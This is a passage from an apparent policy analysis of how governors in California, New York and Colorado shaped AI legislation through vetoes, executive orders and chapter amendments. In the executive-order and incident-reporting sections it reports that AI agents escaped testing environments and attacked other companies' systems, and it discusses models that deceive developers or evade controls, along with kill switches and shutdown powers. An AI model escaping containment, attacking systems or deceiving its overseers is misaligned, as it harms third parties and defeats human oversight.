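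Supporters of the bill blamed lobbying. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a multimillion-dollar industry campaign against the bill, which the group had sponsored. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* concluded that Newsom had largely taken the industry's side. His veto message resembles the coalition's letter, which is consistent with that view but does not show that lobbying changed his mind. He may simply have found the argument convincing.

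Newsom could also sign another bill, SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to report on those procedures to the state. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for them. Once he had signed SB 243, children would have some protection even if he vetoed AB 1064. In terms of the bargaining models, the status quo had moved closer to what he wanted, so he had less to lose by rejecting a stricter bill.

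Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243, but the vetoed bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, did not know what he would sign. Its chief advocacy officer, Danny Weiss, said the group needed "a better understanding of what the governor's concerns are," according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Bauer-Kahan said she was open to talks with Newsom's administration. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025) reported in December that she planned to bring her bill back and that children's advocates were increasing pressure on Newsom to support it.

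Newsom signed SB 1119, a Senate bill, in 2026. Its child safety audits make sense only if children may still use the products, so the bill seems to avoid the ban he feared. It is also strict in ways he had not objected to, with a right to sue and the kind of outside check that was removed from SB 53 the year before.

Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology on a single day in September 2026. By then he might have accepted a stricter chatbot bill than he would have in 2025, so SB 1119 does not show what he would have signed the first time.

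### An executive order in place of a bill

In September 2026, Newsom began to reconsider parts of SB 1047 after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The legislature had already finished its session, so Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on September 18.

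The order did not set any safety rules for developers. It told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law within two months. Newsom asked the agency to consider four ideas in particular:

- placing independent auditors inside large developers' labs
- having outsiders verify the safety plans and risk assessments that companies already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
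- making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model

He also set deadlines for carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws that created standards for outside auditors without requiring developers to use them.

The agency, working with four outside experts, went further in its recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees,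 and shorten companies' deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

These proposals would restore much of what the two bills had lost. SB 1047 had included audits and an off switch, and an early version explicitly allowed courts to order a full shutdown. SB 53 lost its audits in the late cuts. Newsom's support for these ideas in 2026 does not prove that he privately favored them earlier, because the escapes from testing environments had given him new evidence.

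The governor said he issued the order because the federal government had failed to act and California could not wait (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). An order is faster than a bill because it takes effect as soon as the governor signs it and no committee can amend it.

It also lets the governor shape the next bill before legislators write it, which makes a veto less likely to be needed and gives the governor some of the drafting advantage that the bargaining models assign to the legislature. Newsom chose the questions in the order, and his administration produced the answers. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on those answers by December 1, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

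The 2026 order also had a political benefit for Newsom. As a likely candidate for president in 2028, he could show voters that he was acting on AI without yet burdening the companies. He also avoided signing or vetoing a strict bill that someone else had written. The 2024 working group had given him similar advantages, but it followed a veto and delayed new rules for frontier developers. The 2026 order did not replace a pending bill, and it pointed toward stricter rules.

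Newsom could direct state agencies by executive order, but he needed the legislature to impose audits or a kill switch on private companies. On December 1 he said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI laws that had not yet passed. When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, he said he was doing his job. His successor, Xavier Becerra, had called the November report "a starting point that I will build on." Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the deadlines he set for SB 813 and AB 1405 fall that May and December.

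## Bills rewritten between passage and signature: New York's RAISE Act

In California, Newsom signed or vetoed the bills that legislators sent him, and they answered his vetoes with new bills the following year. New York's governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon change it. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier AI models, after legislators agreed to replace its entire text. Both chambers had already passed the original, so its sponsors didn't need to weaken it to win votes, which makes the act unusually clear evidence of how the power to veto can change a bill.

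### How a chapter amendment works

Each bill that becomes law in New York is a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes the first. The events happen in an odd order:

1. Both chambers pass a bill, often in June.
2. The governor's office proposes changes, sometimes as a redline, a marked-up copy of the bill.
3. The governor, the Assembly speaker, the Senate majority leader, the bill's sponsors and their staffs negotiate.
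4. The governor signs the original bill and outlines the agreed changes in an approval memo.
5. The sponsors introduce the changes as a new bill in the next session.
6. Both chambers pass the new bill and the governor signs it, usually between January and March.

When the governor signs the first bill, legislators have agreed to replace its text but have not yet voted on the replacement.

Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* explains the process with an invented example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but doesn't want to be seen vetoing it, so she signs it in return for a promise to pass a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. The $2,000 limit is law until she signs the second bill.

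A few offices negotiate the changes in private. Committees have no new bill to examine during the talks, and the full text becomes public when the sponsors introduce it. The approval memo usually describes the changes only in general terms. Private talks also suit a governor who wants to weaken a popular bill without the headlines of a veto.

The agreement isn't legally binding. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, it is a handshake deal, and the governor can't force legislators to vote for the second bill. They could break their promise and keep the stronger law, but the group knows of no chapter amendment that anyone has stopped or vetoed. Legislators have reason to keep their promise because they will need the governor's signature on other bills and they negotiate the state budget with her every year. When Democrats took control of the state Senate in 2019, they even passed six amendments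 to bills from the year before, when Republicans ran the chamber. But those bills had passed with almost no opposition, so the new majority had little reason to object.

Hochul often uses these deals. Of the 856 bills the legislature passed in 2025, she vetoed 140 and negotiated amendments to another 88, according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025). Many chapter amendments fix technical errors or make small changes. In 2022, for example, Hochul agreed to let the state comptroller review certain contracts before officials signed them, but only if the contracts were worth more than $125,000, instead of $85,000.

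Chapter amendments also shift bargaining power toward the governor. In the basic model, a legislature that wants an AI law at 80 gets one at 60 from a governor who wants 30. But if the governor can propose her own text after the session ends, legislators who can't override a veto must choose between her text and no law. They accept a law at 30, because it is 50 points from what they want and no law is 80 points away. Real legislators have more leverage, since they can refuse the offer, blame the governor for the veto and pass the bill again the next year.

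### The bill that passed in June 2025

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which the legislature passed on June 12, 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. According to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million.

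The definition also included any model made by knowledge distillation if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained models this way.

The bill's strictest rule barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Developers also had to adopt a safety plan before releasing a model and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law firm Willkie (2025) describes a safety incident as either critical harm itself or an event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of it. The state could therefore have learned of some dangers before anyone was hurt.

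An earlier version of the bill would also have required a yearly audit by an outside firm and protected employees who reported dangers. News reports on Hochul's redline list neither provision among her cuts, so legislators had probably dropped both before the bill passed. They may have done so to make a veto less likely.

### Six months of lobbying

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not have to act on it until December. Companies that opposed the bill could spend those months trying to persuade her instead of a whole legislature.

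Much of the campaign came from groups linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums.) In early December, the super PAC began running ads against Bores, a congressional candidate. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that the group claimed the RAISE Act would "crush jobs."

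Another group backed by the firm, the American Innovators Network, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. It paid for online ads and sent text messages to New Yorkers. Gounardes joked to the San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the campaign, that the messages said the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate."

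Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 reelection campaign, and both sides helped her. In October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC.

One person who had read Hochul's redline and disliked it told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." This was a guess, and Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, denied that donations had any effect on her decisions.

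The bill also had strong support. The San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in favor among the 79 legislators received, and reported that 84% of New Yorkers backed it in polls. A governor facing reelection had reason to want to sign an AI safety law, even if she disliked this version.

### The governor's redline

Hochul called up the bill on Monday, December 8, which gave her until December 19 to decide. That week her office sent legislators a redline that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with the text of California's SB 53, almost word for word.

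Hochul implicitly threatened a veto, though she never did so publicly and her spokesperson would not discuss the possibility. One source told Lapowsky that the message was "take it or leave it." City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* reported that a veto looked likely if the redline was Hochul's final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law.

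Hochul's redline went further than part of the tech industry had asked. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, but the redline dropped that wording. In public, Samuels supported following California, saying this would create a national standard.

Legislators had little to lose by rejecting this first offer. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so a copy of it in New York would add little except a second attorney general who could enforce it. One of Lapowsky's sources saw hardly any difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. In the bargaining models' terms, the offer was close to the status quo. But Hochul would have had to defend vetoing a popular bill in the year before an election.

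### What legislators won back

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19 after both sides had made concessions. The negotiators kept their offers private, but the final text shows where legislators won better terms than those in the redline. The last column of the table describes the amending bill, which the New York State Senate has published.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline | Final text |
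|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, including some distilled models | Those with frontier models and annual revenue above $500 million | Same revenue test for most duties, but all frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
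| Safety plan | Required before release, with safeguards that reasonably reduce risk | Developers publish how they "approach" risks | Developers publish "in detail" how they handle risks |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, or events that provide evidence of increased risk | Generally only those that have caused harm | Mostly those that have caused harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
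| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New state office | None | None reported | An office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules |

The shorter reporting deadline is a clear gain over California's law. The reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that it has, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

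The new office may matter more in the long run. It can write rules to implement the law, while the California agency that oversees SB 53 lacks such broad power, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm adds that the Department of Financial Services has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade. Large developers will fund the office through fees. They must also file a statement with it naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. Those that fail to file must pay $1,000 for each day they are late.

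The change from "approach" to "handle" probably matters less. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suggests it may make no practical difference, because the same detailed list of topics follows either word. She also notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and New York's law does not. The RAISE Act is therefore weaker than California's law on that point, although Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country."

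Legislators lost the argument over which companies to cover. The act defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million, but a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it earns much revenue, and some Chinese developers earn less than their American rivals. Companies below the threshold will have to report incidents if they train a frontier model that is available in New York. However, the section on fines mentions only large developers, so a smaller company could apparently ignore this duty without facing those penalties.

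Legislators also failed to restore the ban on unsafe releases. Under the final text, a company can run its safety tests, publish poor results and release the model anyway, unless its own safety plan rules that out. Developers must follow their plans, and the attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer doesn't. A promise not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities is therefore binding, but a company can choose to make a weaker one.

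The final text is broader than the bill it replaced in at least one respect. Gluck points out that the original counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct and that conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing it. The new text covers foreseeable risks to which a developer's work would "materially contribute," which should be easier to show.

### From signature to law

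For three months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the law's text was the version she had refused to accept. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described the negotiated terms instead. It said the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations," an increase over California's law, but the bill Hochul had signed that day set the maximum at $30 million.

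Gounardes and Bores introduced the amending bill on January 8, 2026. Newsom boasted in a speech the same day that New York had "adopted our approach." The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 on January 28 and the Assembly passed it on March 11, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, had told the San Francisco Public Press that if legislators missed that date, they would not be "doing our jobs correctly." They passed the amending bill a week before the deadline, but it did not reach Hochul until March 20, and she signed it on March 27. The original RAISE Act, including its ban on unsafe releases and its $30 million fines, was therefore in force for about eight days.

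The amending bill repealed the original rules and moved the starting date to January 1, 2027, which explains why lawyers and journalists gave different dates when Hochul signed the first bill. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that it would be enforceable after 90 days, as the text she signed stated. Andrews gave the date in the deal, January 2027, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

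Legislators kept their informal agreement with Hochul even though they had more formal power after she signed the bill. Refusing her terms in December would probably have meant a veto, but in March they could have kept the stronger law by doing nothing. Only one senator voted against the amending bill, which suggests how much legislators value keeping their word to a governor or fear the consequences of breaking it.

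### Hochul's reasons

In her approval memo, Hochul wrote that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." She said the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications," including standard criteria for safety plans. In a separate statement, she said the law would create a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government failed to act.

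The complaint that the bill was too vague could explain some of the changes. Developers might not have known in advance what a court would call an "unreasonable" risk, and the final text lists ten topics that a safety plan must cover. But vagueness can't explain why the maximum fines fell by 90%, or why developers now have to report the theft of a model only if it injures someone. The word "clarifications" also understates the amendment, which replaced the whole bill and, by the San Francisco Public Press's count, was more than twice as long.

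Hochul's wish to match California explains more of the changes, including the revenue test and the removal of the ban. Companies that operate in both states benefit from one set of rules. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy," and Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support. But Hochul accepted a reporting deadline and fines for repeat violations that differ from California's, so she did not treat uniformity as essential.

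### Why the sponsors accepted

Bores and Gounardes had wanted California's law, SB 53, to be a minimum for New York to build on. The tech industry hoped it would become the maximum, since other states would find it harder to pass stricter laws if the two largest Democratic states had the same law. Bores argued that the deal had defeated this plan and "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety," according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*.

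Gounardes described the deal as a pragmatic compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incidents and that "we could not get them to see our point of view." He was "happy where we ended" but planned to try again.

His reasoning depends on whether strengthening an existing law is easier than passing a new one. The new office improves the sponsors' chances. From 2028 it must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders on the incidents it has reviewed, and it can recommend changes to the law. Its reports could supply evidence for a stricter bill. But if the governor is content with the law, she has a better fallback than she had in 2025, which in the bargaining models makes her less willing to compromise.

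### Whether the law still gives early warning

Critics say the deal turned a law meant to prevent disasters into one that mostly records them. The San Francisco Public Press makes this case mainly through the example of stolen model weights. A thief can run the model without its developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards, such as those that stop it from explaining how to make a biological weapon. An AI safety expert told the outlet that such a theft calls for an immediate report. Under the final text, a developer has to report it only if it results in death or bodily injury.

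Richling said the sponsors had written the original provision to close that loophole in California's law. They saw a theft as "enough of a red flag" to report by itself. Under their bill, a theft was reportable only if there was also evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but no one had to be hurt first.

The same problem arises when a developer loses control of a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when their agents escaped from testing environments in September 2026. Under the bill that passed in 2025, a developer would have had to report such an escape if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text requires a report if the escape causes death or injury, if it leads to catastrophic harm, or if the model has deceived its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A serious escape that met none of these conditions could go unreported in New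 York.

The critics slightly overstate their case, because the rule on deception applies even when no one is injured. A developer that catches a model secretly evading its controls outside a test may have to report it within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes harm, but they depend on what a company chooses to assess.

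The new office could restore more of what the sponsors lost. The law lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency, so it might ask developers about thefts and escapes that injure nobody. A company could object that the legislature deliberately left those events out of the definition, and a court would then have to decide how far the office's power extends.

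The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill whose text Rep. Trahan's office published, uses much of the wording of New York's definition of an incident, but it counts the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if no one is hurt.

### A veto in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required accuracy warnings on generative AI platforms, rather than signing it with a chapter amendment. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez had introduced the bill after Meta's AI system invented sexual harassment allegations against several state legislators, including both of them.

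The duty to show a warning was lighter than anything in the RAISE Act. Some platforms, including ChatGPT, already show such a warning, while X's Grok has one only in its terms of service. But Hochul objected that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach." It would have applied to artistic and expressive content that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought it might violate constitutional free speech protections.

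Trade groups whose members include OpenAI and Meta had made a similar constitutional argument against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied Hochul on it, according to Campbell. Hochul may have been persuaded by the argument or by the influence of the groups making it, as Newsom may have been when he vetoed California's chatbot bill.

An amendment exempting films, games and other creative work could have met Hochul's objection, and she was making such deals at the time. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reported that the bill was one of 61 she acted on in the same batch, and that she negotiated chapter amendments to at least five of those and vetoed 21.

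It is not clear whether anyone tried to reach a deal on this bill. Campbell's report mentions no offer from either side before the veto. Vanel said he had worked with the industry on wording "flexible enough" for different platforms, and that he hoped to compromise with the governor's office the next year. His comments suggest that he and Hochul had not yet discussed the details, but the talks that produce chapter amendments are private, so an offer could have failed without becoming public.

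Hochul may also have had less to gain from signing the accuracy bill than the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act gave her a prominent AI safety law in 2025, before an election, and a veto would have drawn national attention. The accuracy bill had a lower profile, and she vetoed it after the 2026 election. She also didn't need it to show that she was willing to regulate AI. Four days after the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*).

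## Laws signed on the understanding that they will be revised: Colorado

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed an AI law in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. New York's negotiators had agreed on the RAISE Act's new terms before Governor Hochul signed it, but in Colorado nobody had settled what to change. Legislators argued about the changes for two years, postponed the law once, and in May 2026 passed a weaker law to replace it from January 2027.

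A veto in 2024 would have forced the bill's supporters to start over. Because the governor reluctantly signed it, they have a law that they can in principle keep by blocking every attempt to change it. But if the law takes effect late, the governor and industry have time to seek changes before any company has to comply.

### What the 2024 law required

The law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with Connecticut's James Maroney on matching bills they hoped other states would copy. When Governor Lamont's veto threat stopped Maroney's bill, Rodriguez had to either drop his own or let Colorado act first and alone. The Polis administration wanted him to turn the bill into a task force, according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), an article in The Sum & Substance, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site. Rodriguez went ahead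 with the bill, which passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of finding that a system had discriminated. Most companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments.

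Deployers had to tell people in advance that AI would help decide their case. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

Some consumer advocates thought even this version was too weak. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, criticized its enforcement and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. But he told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill was as good as he could hope for, because it originated in model legislation by Workday, a company that sells hiring software. Workday welcomed the law but said it had not worked on it with Colorado's legislators.

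### The governor's reservations

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a national business lobby, urged Polis to veto the bill. Legislators could not have overridden a veto, because the bill passed on the last day of the session. But Polis signed it on May 17, "with reservations."

In his signing letter, Polis complained that the law created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He feared that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and competition, and wanted Congress to set national rules. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) adds that he told industry leaders and others to use the time before the law took effect to "fine tune the provisions."

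The law's late start date, February 1, 2026, helped persuade Governor Jared Polis to sign it. Earlier in the month of the signing, he had told reporters that the date would leave "ample time for any improvements," The Colorado Sun reported. MultiState counted two legislative sessions in which to change the law, but in practice legislators had one, because the second would open on January 14, 2026, only 18 days before the law took effect.

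Companies could now cite the governor's own concerns about the law. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), sent a week after the signing, a group of trade associations told Polis that they shared the concerns in his letter and that most of their own objections had not been addressed.

In June, less than a month after Polis signed the law, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, its sponsor, publicly promised revisions that would weaken it. They planned to narrow the definition of AI, put more of the burden on developers than on the companies that use their products, and replace advance disclosures with investigations after the fact. The right to appeal would have become little more than a right to complain to the attorney general.

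### Industry turns down a weaker law

Rodriguez introduced his revision, SB 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended. The bill, titled *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report risks of discrimination to the attorney general. It would also have postponed enforcement until January 2027. But it kept the impact assessments and required them to cover new subjects, such as violations of labor law.

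Business groups opposed the bill anyway. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that it still didn't make clear when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision and gave companies only seven days to fix a violation, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The Colorado Bankers Association warned that banks would have to notify customers every time they blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, told the committee, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted."

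On May 5 Rodriguez asked the committee to kill his own bill, and it did so by five votes to two. He had considered using the bill only to delay the law until April 2026. But if he had sent that version to the full Senate, other senators might have extended the delay to January 2027, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Killing the bill denied the law's opponents an easy way to postpone the law.

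Later that day Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. House Democrats tried the next day to insert a delay into an unrelated bill, but that failed too, according to The National Law Review (2025).

Rodriguez had shown that he could protect the law by doing nothing, but Polis called the legislature back in August, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, and put the AI law on the agenda. On August 24 consumer advocates and part of the tech industry reached a tentative deal. It collapsed the next morning, mainly over how far developers and deployers should be liable when their systems discriminate. Rodriguez told the Senate, "Big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability."

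The special session couldn't end until legislators had dealt with AI, so Rodriguez gave up on rewriting the law and moved its effective date to June 30, 2026. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the bill in protest. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she told The Colorado Sun (2025). Polis signed the delay on August 28, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025).

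The new date fell about seven weeks after the 2026 session ended, so legislators had that whole session to revise the law and a reason to finish before adjourning.

### A deal made outside the legislature

In October 2025 Polis convened a working group that included tech companies, business associations, labor groups, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition. The group published a proposal in March 2026. The resulting bill, SB 26-189, contained many of the group's recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats (2026).

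The group's members pleaded with legislators not to change the main points of their agreement, and legislators mostly complied, according to Klamann's *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*. Timing also discouraged changes, because Rodriguez introduced the bill on May 1, 12 days before the session ended, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14.

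Polis, like Newsom after his veto of SB 1047, had moved the drafting to a group he had chosen. But California's group consisted of experts, while Colorado's included organizations that wanted strict rules. A legislator who wanted a stronger bill would have had to break a deal that consumer and labor groups had helped make.

### How the two laws differ

| | SB 24-205, signed in 2024 | SB 26-189, signed in 2026 |
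|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No such duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year and after major changes | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice that AI will help make a decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
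| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, and the part AI played | Description of the decision and the part AI played, within 30 days |
| Right to correct wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; companies have a defense if they find and fix their own violations and follow a recognized risk framework | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first |

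The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them, whereas the old law also required companies to look for discrimination beforehand. The new law no longer covers decisions about legal services, and it exempts most health care providers and insurers from most of its rules, except when they make decisions about employment. It also drops a rule that required companies to tell consumers they were dealing with an AI system if this wasn't obvious.

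The new law weakens the right to human review in one way, because an employer that receives thousands of applications could argue that reviewing each rejection isn't commercially reasonable, even though it would be technically feasible. But the law also strengthens the right by defining what a review involves. The reviewer must have training, look at the relevant evidence, have the power to overturn the decision and not simply defer to the system. The 2024 law didn't specify any of this.

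The 2026 law also resolves the dispute over liability that ended the August talks. If an AI system contributes to unlawful discrimination, the law divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. In return, a developer generally can't use a contract to make its customers pay for the developer's share.

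Enforcement may be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

### Why the deadline didn't save the strict law

In the basic bargaining model, the start date should have helped the 2024 law's supporters. On the scale used earlier, legislators want a law at 80 and the governor wants one at 30. If the state has no AI law, the governor can hold legislators to 60. Once a law at 80 is on the books, legislators can keep it by passing nothing, which leaves the governor no bill to veto. He would sign almost any revision, because he prefers anything between 30 and 80 to the existing law.

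The deadline put pressure on the law's opponents. Polis and the tech industry had to keep asking for more time, and businesses had to prepare for rules that might change. The deadline also put pressure on public bodies. Organizations of school boards and school executives said schools couldn't afford to comply by February 2026, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* (2025). Legislators who supported the law would have had to answer to these organizations as well as to tech companies.

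The model may also set legislators' preferred strictness too high. About half a dozen House Democrats voted against the bill in 2024, and others may have voted for it expecting changes before it took effect. If most legislators wanted a law at 45, they would have weakened the one at 80 whoever was governor. The lopsided votes in 2026 are consistent with this but don't prove it, because by then business and consumer groups were asking legislators for the same bill.

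Postponing the law was also easier for legislators than agreeing on a revision, and it didn't require them to vote to repeal any protections. Each delay kept the law's rules from taking effect, which suited the companies that opposed them. Those companies also got better terms by waiting, as a governor can with a strategic veto. In May 2025 they rejected a bill that kept impact assessments and gave them seven days to fix violations. A year later they got a law that dropped the assessments and gave them 60 days.

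Finally, supporters couldn't be sure that the strict law would ever work as written. Suppose they want a law at 80 but think it has only a 40% chance of taking effect and being enforced, and that otherwise the state will have no AI law, which is 0 on the scale. Holding out leaves them 48 points from their goal on average. A law at 35 that is sure to take effect leaves them 45 points away, so they should accept it.

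The strict law still seems to have given supporters some leverage. The notice and human review requirements in the 2026 law go further than the plan that Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez announced in June 2024. In Connecticut, Maroney started with a similar bill but never got it past Lamont. His 2026 law covers automated decisions only in employment, while Colorado's also covers education, housing, lending and government services.

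Polis doesn't appear to have favored regulation more than Lamont did. EPIC, a privacy group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that he publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. But Connecticut's law has rules on AI companions and whistleblowers that Colorado's lacks, so the comparison shows only that Colorado's supporters did better on automated decisions.

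### A lawsuit and a reluctant enforcer

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case a few months after President Trump issued an order against state AI laws.

xAI's lawsuit came too late to explain the biggest cuts. Rodriguez had offered to drop the duty of reasonable care a year earlier, and the working group had published its proposal the month before the suit. But the suit made holding out for the strict law riskier, and it may have discouraged legislators from restoring what the group had removed. EPIC notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so some or all of its claims may be moot.

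Weiser's decision that spring not to enforce the 2024 law affected the deadline more directly. Only he could enforce it, so he could spare companies its penalties without a vote in the legislature. Companies still had some reason to want a new law, because Weiser or a successor could later decide to enforce the existing one. In 2024 his office had told legislators it feared the bill had too few safeguards, but by May 2025 he had joined Polis in asking for a delay.

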